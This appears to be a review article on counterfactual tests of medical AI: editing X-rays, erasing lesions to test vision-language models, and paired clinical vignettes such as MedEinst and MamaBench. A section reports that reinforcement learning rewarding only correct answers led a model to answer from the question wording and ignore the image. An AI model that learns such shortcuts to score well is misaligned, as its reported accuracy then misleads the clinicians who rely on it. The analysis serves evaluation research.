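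They compared five editors on 2,400 requests to add or remove one of six findings. An edit counted as valid if it made the requested change, made no other change and left a good image:

| Editor | Valid edits | Edits with an unrequested change |
|---|---|---|
| **Spatially gated editor** | 93.5% | 0.8% |
| **Same editor, final pasting only** | 91.8% | 1.4% |
| **RadEdit** | 82.7% | 7.0% |
| **InstructX2X** | 79.1% | 8.0% |
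| **PRISM** | 78.3% | 9.0% |

Mixing during denoising adds only 1.7 percentage points to what pasting achieves alone. Pasting is a crude but effective way to protect the rest of the image if the software has chosen the right region. Among 480 requests involving X-rays with a medical device, the device remained in 476. This result is useful for testing drains, although a separate count for drains would be more useful.

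Two readers checked the images for 240 of the requests without knowing which editor had produced each image. They judged 93.3% of the gated editor's images valid, compared with 91.7% for pasting alone and 82.1% for RadEdit. These figures were close to those for the full set. All the images came from MIMIC-CXR, which Afaq and Raza also used to train their editor, so the ranking might change at another hospital.

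### Putting the causal diagram into the generator

Text prompts leave it to the generator to decide what belongs together. A deep structural causal model makes the user decide. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, start from a causal diagram and train neural networks to supply its rules. For an X-ray, the rule might be

image = *g*(background, pneumothorax, drain).

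The software can then carry out Pearl's three steps on a real image. To remove the air and keep the drain, the user sets the pneumothorax to "absent" and the drain to "present". This requires no mask, but the user has to know the diagram. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods, assuming the diagram is known.

Even with a correct diagram, *g* may not learn the two effects separately. In the invented set, only 10 of the 1,000 images show a drain without a pneumothorax, so the network has few examples to learn from. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, suggest resampling the training images until the causes are independent. For the invented set, that means 81 images per 1,000 with only a drain, 91 with only a pneumothorax, 9 with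 both and 819 with neither. Each of the 10 drain-only images would appear about eight times. Resampling removes the correlation but adds no variety, and it fails completely if one combination never occurs in the original images.

Without a true counterfactual image for comparison, Monteiro and colleagues check properties that any correct answer must have. Let *f*(*x*, *p*, *q*) be the editor's output when it changes the causes of image *x* from *p* to *q*:

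- **Composition:** a request for no change should return the same image, so *f*(*x*, *p*, *p*) = *x*. Repeating the request many times makes small distortions visible.
- **Reversibility:** changing a cause and then changing it back should restore the original, so *f*(*f*(*x*, *p*, *q*), *q*, *p*) = *x*. This applies only when each image corresponds to a single set of background factors.
- **Effectiveness:** the edited image should show the requested causes. If an ideal observer read the causes off the new image, the answer would be *q*.

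The three checks can reveal a bad editor, but an editor can pass all of them and still give the wrong answer for an individual patient. In Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's example, one mechanism adds the disease by changing a brightness of *y* to *y* + 1, and the other by changing it to −*y*. Both leave the brightness alone when the disease status stays the same, can be reversed exactly, and produce a brightness in the range found in diseased patients. Yet they give different results for almost every patient.

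Composition and reversibility are also easy to satisfy. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that always returns the original image scores perfectly on both. Only effectiveness detects this failure. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) says effectiveness is the hardest to measure without bias because no ideal observer exists. In practice, researchers use another classifier instead.

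### When a classifier checks the edit

Suppose the classifier used to check the edits itself identifies pneumothorax by looking for a chest drain. If an editor removes the air and keeps the drain, as a disease-changed test requires, the classifier still labels the image as pneumothorax and the edit counts as a failure. If an editor erases the drain and leaves the air, the classifier labels the image as free of pneumothorax and the edit counts as a success.

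An evaluator who trusts this checker will choose the second editor. If the diagnostic model under test also relies on drains, it will switch from "pneumothorax" to "no pneumothorax" on the second editor's images and appear to track the disease. Every score would look good because the editor, the checker and the diagnostic model would share the same error. This could easily happen when all three learn from the same public X-rays. Monteiro and colleagues warn that the classifiers used for checking may use shortcuts when the causes are correlated in the data.

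A checking classifier can also give high scores to exaggerated edits. Xing and colleagues compared several generators on requests to add or remove a pleural effusion. Judged only by effectiveness, the best by far was an older type called a hierarchical variational autoencoder, which succeeded in 99% of cases according to the checking classifier, compared with 66% for the team's own generator. But it also produced the least realistic images, about 15 times further from real X-rays on the team's measure, and the patient's sex remained recognisable in only 77% of them, compared with 97%.

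How edits are checked can matter as much as which editor made them. In the same study, a classifier confirmed only 57% of RadEdit's effusion edits, whereas Afaq and Raza's readers found the requested change in 92% of RadEdit's images. The two studies used different X-rays and findings, so the figures do not contradict each other, but an evaluator could not apply either success rate to a new test. Using a classifier to train an editor can widen the gap between the classifier's judgments and people's. Afaq and Raza trained their editor with a finding classifier, and they caution that an editor can satisfy such a classifier without making a medically appropriate change.

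A checker trained on balanced data, like the second classifiers in the RadEdit study, is less likely to share the error. Blinded readers are better still, because they can look for the air and the drain separately. But they can't tell whether an image is free of traces from the editing. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues had three radiologists read lung CT scans, including some in which software had added or removed a cancer. Before they knew about the tampering, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and called 94% of those with a removed tumour healthy. Once told about it, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the added tumours and 87% of the removed ones.

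This is partly good news for counterfactual tests, since it means an edit can change the depicted disease convincingly enough to change an expert's diagnosis. It also means an expert's approval is weak evidence of what a network might detect. *RoentMod* acknowledges that its edited X-rays may contain subtle changes invisible to human readers. Readers are more useful for catching edits that failed outright, as the trainee physicians in Gurram's study did.

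## Erasing lesions to test vision-language models

A vision-language model receives a question along with the image, and it can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. Gurram points out that most questions in the standard medical collections are about findings that are present. A model can therefore score well by answering "yes" to "Is there a polyp?" without using the image. Evaluators test for this by keeping the question fixed and either replacing the whole image or erasing only the lesion.

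### Removing or replacing the whole image

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, ran seven models on yes-or-no questions from three public collections, which makes 21 combinations of model and dataset. They asked each question with the real image, with no image, with a black image and with a random image from the same collection. The averages were:

| Input | Accuracy | Confidence | "Yes" answers | Same answer as with the real image |
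|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real image** | 76.2% | 87.1% | 48.7% | |
| **Text only** | 54.4% | 79.0% | 49.6% | 60.4% |
| **Black image** | 54.0% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| **Random image** | 56.0% | 90.1% | 29.4% | 61.9% |

Many of the matches in the last column will occur by chance, because there are only two possible answers. If a model answers "yes" to 48.7% of questions with the real image and, independently, to 30.4% with a black one, the two answers will match in 0.487 × 0.304 + 0.513 × 0.696 = 50.5% of cases. The same calculation gives 50.0% for text only and 50.5% for random images, so the models repeated their answers only 7 to 11 percentage points more often than expected by chance. Even that may be an overestimate, because the "yes" rates are averages. A model that answers "yes" to 80% of questions whatever the image would match its own answers 68% of the time by chance.

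Without the right image, the models' accuracy was only slightly better than chance, so most of their advantage on these questions came from the image. It is more worrying that they were more confident with a random patient's image than with the real one. A black image cut the share of "yes" answers from 49% to 30%, so it isn't neutral either, and Wu and colleagues warn that it may act as a cue of its own.

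They also tried to use these changes to predict which of a model's answers were wrong. An unchanged answer was almost useless as a sign that the model had got that question wrong, with an AUC of 0.538. How far the probabilities shifted towards the opposite answer was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.711.

Other studies report that models keep far more of their accuracy without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading 2025 models on six sets of questions about images and found that they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often a guess would be right. By the same measure, Wu and colleagues' models kept 71% of their accuracy (54.4/76.2) while barely beating a coin toss.

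In a second, more convincing experiment in *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On questions held back for testing, it outscored every leading model they tried and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Many of the answers must therefore be predictable from the wording of the questions.

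If a model can answer a benchmark's questions without the image, the benchmark is at fault. *PathoJev* (2026) describes two sizes of a pathology model that were almost equally accurate on one set of questions with the image, at 94.6% and 95.1%. Without it, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 62.1% and the larger one's only to 86.2%. The larger model could answer more questions from the text alone, but it may still use the image when it has one.

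### When training rewards only the answer

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, defined several scores for reliance on the image:

- The **Visual Reliance Score** is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with a shuffled one.
- **Blank Drop** is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with a plain grey one.
- **Image Sensitivity** is the share of answers that change when the image is shuffled, whether or not they were right.

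The researchers applied the scores to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning. This training rewards correct final answers, whether the model gets them from the image or from the wording.

On 400 questions, reinforcement learning with images and text raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, but Image Sensitivity fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. On one of the four question sets, the Visual Reliance Score rose from 0.09 to 0.17 even though Image Sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%. The model changed fewer answers, but more of the changes affected whether it was right.

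A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), weakens part of this result. It reports nearly identical figures for the same models and finds that the gain in accuracy is not statistically significant. It also describes a shuffled image as the same picture with its patches scrambled, whereas the earlier paper describes it as another image from the collection, so it is unclear which change the models were responding to. But the follow-up adds a clearer sign that the models rely on text. With no image, accuracy rose from 34.5% before reinforcement learning to 54.8% after it, close to the 58.8% with the image.

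The team then rewarded a model for changing its answer when the original image was replaced with a similar-looking one that had a different correct answer. Accuracy rose to 63.3%, but the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling also rose, from 52% to 70%, so training on one kind of swap did not make the model more responsive to another.

### Swapping one patient for another

Substituting a random image may change the patient, the body part and the type of scan at once. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) made more careful swaps. They replaced each chest X-ray with one from another patient with the same label for the finding being tested, and separately with one from a patient with the opposite label. A correct answer should stay the same after the same-label swap and change after the opposite-label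 swap. The two swaps thus work as an appearance-changed test and a disease-changed test, although many other features of the image also change.

Of the five vision-language models in the study, LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question it answered. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers after an opposite-label swap and 13.6% after a same-label swap, so its changes did not track the disease. The other three changed 48% to 54% after an opposite-label swap and 22% to 26% after a same-label swap. They made some use of the finding, but kept about half of their correct answers even when the new patient had the opposite label.

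Some of those labels may be wrong because they come from radiology reports, but label errors are unlikely to explain most of the failures. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82% against the same kind of label, while the AI systems scored 50% to 73%.

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region where radiologists had marked the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three models that used the image. A black box of the same size changed 3% to 10% when placed in a far corner, and 10% to 15% when placed at a matched position, usually the mirror image of the marked region. Hiding the finding therefore had an effect beyond that of adding a black box, but most of the correct answers did not change.

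The study included an ordinary image classifier, which received no question. It followed the labels of the swapped X-rays better than any of the vision-language models, but hiding the marked region changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. It may have relied on signs outside the marked region or on context cues. It also tended to answer "yes", and did so for 77% of images of pure noise. Swapping the whole X-ray changes the lesion, the other signs and the context together, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model uses the lesion has to change the lesion alone.

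### One lesion and several edits

Gurram's study does this by combining each erasure with edits that leave the lesion intact. The main test has 507 cases. In 219 of them, experts had outlined a lesion: 83 colonoscopy pictures with polyps, 42 breast ultrasounds, 41 chest X-rays, 36 brain MRI scans and 17 CT or MRI scans of various body parts. The other 288 are healthy images of the same five types. Each model received the same question about every version of a case:

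| Version | What the software does | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | Nothing | Present |
| **Erasure** | Widens the outline by 5 pixels and fills it with healthy-looking tissue | Absent |
| **Control edit** | Fills an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact | Present |
| **Ring control** | Fills a ring that starts 2 pixels outside the lesion and leaves the lesion intact | Present |
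| **Healthy image** | Nothing | Absent |

The control edit guards against a model that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit, and the ring control guards against one that does so when the edit is close to where the lesion should be. Gurram used the ring control on a separate set of 179 cases, and only with a purpose-built model and its base model. The main test also includes 170 spoiled images, for which the right response is to ask for a better image.

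A model could answer that the finding was present or absent, refer the case to a doctor, or ask for a better image. The Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG) compares its answers after the two kinds of edit:

ESG = P(absent or refer | erasure) − P(absent or refer | control edit).

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and so does one that answers "absent" after every edit.

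The score is necessary because a model can avoid claiming erased lesions by hardly ever claiming a lesion at all. These are some of the results:

| Model | Correct when the lesion is intact | Erased lesions claimed | Healthy images with a claimed finding | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MedScope-4B** | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
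| **GPT-6 Astra** | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | 14.4% | 5.5% | 24.7% | 0.146 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best on images with the lesion erased, but it was right about only 14.4% of those with the lesion intact, and its ESG was the lowest of all the models tested. Gurram attributes this to the model answering "absent" to nearly everything. That explanation fits the lesion images, but not the healthy ones, where the model claimed a finding about a quarter of the time.

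Gurram tested nine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions as present, and their ESG ranged from 0.269 to 0.470. Changing the instructions or settings made little difference. Gurram tried a cautious prompt, worked examples, more reasoning and a plain prompt without tools on three of the models, and higher image resolution on two of those three. These models still reported 37% to 66% of the erased lesions as present.

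Gurram takes these results as evidence that the models often answer from the question. The results on healthy images suggest that this only partly explains them. Gemini 4 Argon claimed a finding in 41% of the erased images but only 9% of the healthy ones, although the questions were of the same kind, so something else must differ between the two groups. The erasure may have left signs of disease behind, or the rest of the image may contain context cues. The mix of image types also differs. Nearly a third of the healthy images are CT or MRI scans of various body parts, compared with 8% of the lesion images.

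### Learning the edit instead of the lesion

MedScope-4B is Gurram's own small open model, trained on thousands of erasures, control edits and healthy images. It leads in the main test partly because the same program, LaMa, made the erasures in the test and many of those in training. Gurram therefore remade 125 cases with two programs that MedScope-4B had not been trained on. Its ESG fell from 0.752 with LaMa to 0.664 with TELEA, an older program that leaves smooth patches, and 0.640 with Stable Diffusion, a general image generator. It still scored higher than the three frontier models in this comparison.

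The same 125 cases show why counting how often a model reports erased lesions is not enough. Gemini 4 Argon reported 32.8% of the lesions erased with LaMa as still present, but only 8.8% of those erased with TELEA, apparently because it detected the smooth patches as edits. Its ESG rose only from 0.536 to 0.560, because it also reported more intact lesions as absent after a TELEA edit elsewhere.

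Training on erasures can cause the same problem. Gurram trained one version of the model on erasures without control edits, then used TELEA to edit healthy tissue elsewhere in the image. This version missed 43% of the intact lesions, while versions trained with control edits missed 16% to 23%. Every version also missed some lesions in unedited images, so the edits did not cause all of these errors. The main test would hardly have revealed the problem, because the version trained without control edits had an ESG of 0.708 on it, close to the 0.735 and 0.744 of the versions trained with them.

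The ring control tests whether the location of the edit matters. An early version of MedScope-4B found 143 lesions in the unedited images of the separate set. It then denied 4.2% of them after a distant LaMa edit, 7.7% after a ring edit, 19.6% after LaMa erased half of the lesion and 86.7% after a full erasure. Its answers depended much more on the lesion than on the edit. TELEA led to more denials after the control edits, at 12.6% for distant edits and 20.3% for rings, and chest X-rays accounted for most of the ring errors. Among the lesions that both this model and its untrained base had found, the trained model denied 12 of 17 in chest X-rays after a TELEA ring edit, but none of 33 in breast ultrasounds.

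### A ceiling on what later rules can add

The total-variation limit implies that rules added to a finished model's outputs cannot raise its ESG past a fixed ceiling. To see what this means in practice, Gurram screened 270 rules, which used confidence scores, cropped or mirrored copies of the image, and the outputs of other models. None passed the predefined test on both halves of the validation data.

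Some of the rules improved Gurram's utility score, which gives one point for correctly answering "absent" on an erased or healthy image, gives half a point for referring it, and subtracts two points for claiming a lesion. Combining several signals raised the average score from 0.444 to as much as 0.686 on TELEA edits, but the ESG stayed between 0.55 and 0.61, compared with 0.600 without the rules. The score rose because the model answered "absent" or referred more often, but it was no better at telling an erased lesion from an intact one. The rules may still be useful in a clinic where false alarms are a serious problem.

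Gurram also estimated how well the early model's answers could separate erased images from ring edits, by training a simple classifier on the model's internal representation to do the same task. With LaMa edits, the classifier's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.64 to 0.67, and the gap for the model's own answers was 0.65. The answers therefore already used about as much information as a simple classifier could extract, although a more complex one might find more. For the untrained base model, the classifier's gap was 0.55 to 0.57 but the gap for the answers was only 0.02, so information about the erasure was present but had almost no effect on the answers. However, the 0.02 figure comes from just 54 cases, and the same base model had an ESG of 0.338 on the main test, so its answers probably use more of this information than that figure suggests.

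### What two doctors saw

A lesion reported in an erased image should count as an error only if the erasure removed the lesion. Two trainee physicians, one in internal medicine and one in radiology, checked Gurram's edits by reading 32 originals, 32 erasures, 32 control edits and 32 healthy images. They could barely tell edited images from unedited ones (AUC 0.54 and 0.55). But they still reported a finding in 35 of 64 readings of erased images (54.7%), far above the 10% limit Gurram had set in advance.

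These readers would have failed that limit even with perfect erasures, because they also reported a finding in 23 of their 64 readings of healthy images (36%). For the originals, the figure was 55 of 64 (86%). Erasing the lesion therefore moved their answers about three fifths of the way from the rate for diseased images to the rate for healthy ones. The results varied widely by type of image:

| Image type | Finding reported, erased | Finding reported, healthy | Erased lesions claimed by frontier models |
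|---|---|---|---|
| **Colonoscopy** | 3 of 12 readings | 2 of 12 | 45% |
| **Breast ultrasound** | 10 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 71% |
| **Chest X-ray** | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 60% |
| **Brain MRI** | 8 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 46% |
| **Other CT and MRI** | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 49% |

Gurram concludes that only the colonoscopy erasures worked. The readers also reported findings no more often in the erased CT and MRI scans of other body parts than in healthy ones. But they reported a finding in half of those healthy scans, so this comparison is weak evidence that those erasures worked.

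Both readers reported a finding in 13 of the erased images, but they did not explain their answers. A brain tumour can push the surrounding tissue aside or make it swell, and a breast mass can cast a shadow on an ultrasound image, so filling in the lesion's outline may leave these signs in place. The outline may also have missed part of the lesion. For 4 of the 13 images, the question was only whether there was any abnormality, so another abnormality would have made "yes" correct.

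Afaq and Raza's readers were much more favourable to edited chest X-rays, but they were judging whether an editor had carried out a request. Gurram's readers had to decide whether disease was present in a mixture of edited and unedited images, which is closer to the task the models face.

Gurram then rescored the frontier models according to what the readers had reported. Neither reader had reported a finding in 10 of the 32 erased images, most of them from colonoscopy. The models claimed the lesion in 26% of their answers about these 10. They claimed it in 82% of their answers about the 13 images in which both readers had reported a finding. Gurram's figures imply a rate of about 47% for the 9 images in which only one reader had.

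This steady rise is good evidence that the models were responding partly to something visible. Over all 32 erased images, they claimed a finding about 55% of the time, roughly as often as the two doctors did. On the 10 clean images, they did so 26% of the time, close to their 23.5% average on healthy images in the main test. The headline range of 41% to 62% therefore probably overstates how often these models report a lesion without any visible sign of one. Ten images are too few to show how large the overstatement is. The 95% confidence interval for the 26% runs from 10% to 42%, and Gurram had specified in advance that its lower end should be above 20%.

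Colonoscopy provides the strongest evidence against the frontier models. They found 96% of the 83 polyps in the unedited pictures and still claimed 45% of them after erasure, compared with 1% for MedScope-4B. However, the doctors checked erasures in only six pictures. The models may also have used a shortcut other than answering "yes" because the question mentions a polyp. For example, they could have used the framing of the picture as a cue, since a doctor who finds a polyp usually points the camera at it.

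The doctors' readings also make MedScope-4B's success less clear. The model reported a finding in none of the 10 clean erasures, but in only 4 of the 13 images where both doctors reported one. If those 13 images do show disease, its "absent" answers for them were wrong, even though the test scored them as right. Gurram acknowledges that training on such images, all labelled "absent", may teach a model to discount the signs that remain. Gurram is now running a larger check on 212 images with fully qualified radiologists and endoscopists.

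### Diffuse disease and missed collapsed lungs

Erasure works much better for polyps, which have an edge and healthy tissue around them, than for diffuse disease, which affects a large area with no clear boundary. The main test excludes lesions that cover more than a fifth of the image. On 20 COVID-19 X-rays from another collection, MedScope-4B's ESG was only 0.05. Gurram attributes this to poor erasure, but the score would also be near zero if the model had failed to detect the disease in the first place.

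Editors built for chest X-rays may be better at erasing diffuse disease. In Afaq and Raza's automatic checks, 90.9% of requests to remove consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces) produced a valid edit. But realistic generators may draw a new lesion where the old one was erased. When Gurram used Stable Diffusion for the erasures, an early version of MedScope-4B reported 45 lesions with boxes marking their position, and 41 of the boxes were at the erased site. No doctor checked these images, so the reports could be the model's mistakes or correct readings of lesions the generator had put back.

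The most serious failure was on unedited X-rays of real disease. MedScope-4B answered "no" with near-total confidence on all 48 X-rays of pneumothorax from a collection it had not been trained on. Low resolution was not the main reason, since it still detected no pneumothorax on 42 of the X-rays at their original resolution, while Gemini 4 Argon detected it on 69% of them.

Gurram traced the failure to the training data. Only 54 of about 7,000 chest X-ray examples in the first stage of training were about pneumothorax, and the right answer was "no" in 80% of them. After that stage, the model could still find 40% of the pneumothoraces at full resolution. The last stage, which mixed in general medical questions, removed this ability. The validation set contained no outlined pneumothorax, so validation did not reveal the loss.

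Adding 300 patients from the same collection, half of them with a pneumothorax, to every stage of training partly repaired the damage. The new model found 53 of 100 pneumothoraces in patients it had not been trained on and raised 5 false alarms in 100 healthy ones. Its ESG on the main test was 0.740, compared with 0.758 for the original, so that test could not distinguish the new model from the original, which finds no pneumothoraces.

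## Changing the words of a case

An evaluator can replace one finding in a written case history and know that everything else stayed the same, because the text is all there is to the patient. Erasing a lesion from a scan, by contrast, can leave swelling or a shadow behind. The drawback of written cases is that the writer decides which disease the patient has, and no biopsy or scan can confirm it, so the test is only as good as the writer's medical knowledge.

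In a written disease-changed test, the evaluator keeps the typical story of one disease but changes the finding that distinguishes it from a rival. A large language model should then change its diagnosis. In psychology, the Einstellung effect is the tendency to stick to a familiar solution even though the problem has changed. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) reports that language models did worse than physicians on questions designed to provoke this effect.

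### How MedEinst builds a pair

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a "trap" case with a different correct diagnosis. The material comes from DDXPlus, a public collection of computer-generated patients in which every candidate diagnosis has a probability. The construction has four steps:

1. Keep a patient only if the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest rival differ by less than 0.5%.
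2. Have a language model turn the patient's list of symptoms and past illnesses into a first-person account.
3. Have a language model find the one phrase that is typical of the correct diagnosis but not of the rival, choose a finding of similar weight from DDXPlus's list for the rival, and rewrite that one sentence.
4. Ask GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the new account supports the rival diagnosis, and keep the pair if at least two of them agree.

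Four physicians with more than eight years' experience then rated 1,500 of the pairs on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnoses were appropriate and the edit was minimal. The paper reports that 96.1% of the pairs passed, and the team revised or removed the rest. That figure is not quite consistent with the 94.3% pass rate on the worst single question, because pairs that have to pass all seven questions cannot have a higher pass rate than that. A larger problem is that, as far as the paper describes, the physicians did not diagnose the cases blind, so we don't know how often a doctor would give the "wrong" answer to a trap case.

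### A past clot in place of a past collapse

The paper prints one pair in full. A 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden, stabbing chest pain that worsens when he breathes in, along with shortness of breath, a racing heart and low blood oxygen. A relative has had a pneumothorax. In the control case, he has had one himself, and the correct answer is another pneumothorax. In the trap case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The correct answer is then pulmonary embolism, in which a clot travels to the lungs and blocks an artery.

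The edit changes only his medical history and leaves his signs as they were, which makes one disease more likely and the other less so. Whether that is enough to make embolism the more likely diagnosis depends on how strongly the rest of the story points to pneumothorax. In an invented example, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of pneumothorax when the story includes neither past illness. If a past clot makes embolism 3 times as likely, pneumothorax is still ahead by 4 to 3. If it makes embolism 10 times as likely, embolism is ahead by 10 to 4.

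The trap case should be easy under DDXPlus's own probabilities. The filter kept only near-ties, so the original patient was almost as likely to have an embolism as a pneumothorax, even though his past pneumothorax favoured the latter. The other details of his case must therefore favour embolism. But a doctor would probably think they favour pneumothorax, since he is a young male smoker with a family history of it. The paper itself also describes control cases as typical presentations of the correct disease, which is hard to reconcile with a near-tie.

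In an emergency department, neither version of the case would be enough to settle the diagnosis. The doctor would order imaging, so a model that named both conditions and recommended a scan would be giving good advice. The paper's worked solution lists the past clot as ruling out a pneumothorax, but a clot in the leg does not prevent a lung from collapsing. The pair is better seen as a test of whether a model gives a past clot as much weight as DDXPlus does.

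### What the Bias Trap Rate measures

Chen and colleagues' main score is the Bias Trap Rate:

The Bias Trap Rate is the fraction of pairs in which the model repeats its control-case diagnosis for the trap case, counting only pairs where it diagnosed the control case correctly.

Leaving out pairs where the model missed the control case is meant to separate fixation from ignorance. The paper also reports how often a model got both cases right, and dividing that by its accuracy on control cases gives the other possible outcomes:

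| Model | Control case right | Then trap case right | Then same diagnosis repeated | Then some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| **Baichuan-M2-32B (medical)** | 45% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| **ECR-Agent (built on Qwen3-32B)** | 69% | 35% | 34% | 31% |

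A model that narrowed every case down to the right two diseases and then picked one at random would get half of the control cases right and have a Bias Trap Rate of 50%. GPT-5's two main figures are close to these, so a rate of about 50% is not alarming in itself. The split between the outcomes is more informative. After a correct control case, the random model would repeat the old diagnosis and move to the new one equally often, whereas GPT-5 repeated the old one almost twice as often. Something in the shared story made it favour the original disease. That could be fixation, or it could be a reasonable reading of cases like the young smoker's.

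The models' written reasoning gives better evidence of fixation. GPT-5's reasoning omitted the changed finding in more than 35% of its errors. Another copy of GPT-5 classified the errors, and human experts checked a subset. Pneumothorax may still be a defensible answer if the reasoning weighs the past clot, but reasoning that omits the clot doesn't show that the model considered it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models develop stronger prior beliefs and become more prone to traps. The results don't support this well, since the paper reports no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell for traps less often than several weaker models. ECR-Agent, the team's own system, checks each finding against the candidate diseases. It did best, but it had already worked through 853 cases produced in the same way as the test cases, so it may have learned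 DDXPlus's rules as well as a better way to diagnose.

### MamaBench and the harder second case

For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases instead of using computer-generated patients. The cases cover pregnancy, birth and childhood illness, in the words of a patient or parent. The clinicians made the second case in each pair by changing as little as possible in the first: a symptom, the severity, a risk factor, the timing or an additional illness.

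The paper defines fixation as repeating the first diagnosis in the second case, but its formula for the Bias Trap Rate counts any wrong answer to the second case, including a diagnosis that fits neither case. The rates ranged from 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the team's retrieval method to 50.4% for GLM-5. They can't be compared with the rates in *MedEinst*, where GPT-5's 52% would become 71% under this looser formula.

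Even as a measure of failure on the second case, the rate needs a comparison that the paper leaves out. The retrieval method picks out the clinical facts in a case, checks whether the guideline passages it has found cover them, and searches again for any that are missing. With this method, GPT-4o produced the following counts:

| | Second case right | Second case wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First case right** | 107 | 60 |
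| **First case wrong** | 32 | 18 |

The Bias Trap Rate, the share of pairs with a correct first answer in which GPT-4o missed the second case, is 60/167, or 35.9%. GPT-4o solved the second case about equally often after a correct first answer (107 of 167 pairs, 64%) and after a wrong one (32 of 50, also 64%). If it had been fixated on its first diagnosis, it should have done worse after getting the first case right. In three simpler versions of the retrieval method, the two shares were within three percentage points of each other.

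The second cases were harder. GPT-4o solved 77% of the first cases and 64% of the second. The scoring may be one reason, since another language model judged the answers and was strict about details that change the treatment. If an edit made an illness more severe, an answer that named the right illness but not its severity could be marked wrong.

Some fixation could still be hidden in these numbers. A model that knows a topic well should tend to solve both cases in a pair, and fixation could cancel out that advantage. Counting how often the model repeated the first diagnosis would help show whether this happened, and Adewuyi and colleagues must have the model's answers. Until they publish them, the trap rates in *MamaBench* are best read as error rates on difficult cases. By that measure, the retrieval method helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 a little, reducing its failures from 46 of 178 pairs to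 36 of 177.

### The same patient in other words

The reverse test keeps every clinical fact and changes the wording, so the diagnosis should stay the same. The hard part is making sure the facts are unchanged. Software that compares sentences by their overall content can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as similar.

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) therefore used software to check that each reworded question and its original implied each other. GPT-4o-mini reworded 200 medical exam questions in ten ways each, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing medical terms with everyday ones. Of the 2,000 versions, 1,776 passed this check, and 1,761 remained after two language models and a clinician reviewed them.

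The team tested 16 small open models and took each model's most probable answer, which eliminated random variation between runs. On average, a rewording changed 7% to 17% of a model's answers. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. The second range is higher partly because each question had almost nine rewordings on average. Rephrasing the question itself and switching to everyday language tended to be the most disruptive.

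Stability can be a poor guide to quality. The smallest version of Qwen2.5 had the fewest such flips on one of the two question sets because it got only 29% of those questions right. Some of the instability came from compressing the models to save memory. On the other set, Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 20% of questions when compressed and 12% at full precision.

Rewording questions can change a model's answers without changing its overall accuracy. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reworded questions about pathology slides for four vision-language systems and found no detectable change in accuracy, although 8% to 23% of the answers changed. Gains on some questions offset losses on others. Similarly, AUC can remain stable when a laboratory rescans its slides, even if some answers change.

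Adding an irrelevant sentence can reduce a model's accuracy more than rewording the case does. In one example from *EXCISE* (2026), the correct answer is smudge cells, the burst white blood cells found in a common leukaemia. When the question also mentioned that the patient's aunt had a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, Llama 3.1 8B answered "teardrop cells". Sentences like this, each written to evoke a particular wrong option, lowered the accuracy of nine open models by between 19 and 32 percentage points. A model could label the sentence irrelevant and still use it as a clue. Turning off the parts of the network that earlier work had linked to distraction did not solve the problem, because the model then avoided whatever option the sentence suggested, even when it was correct.

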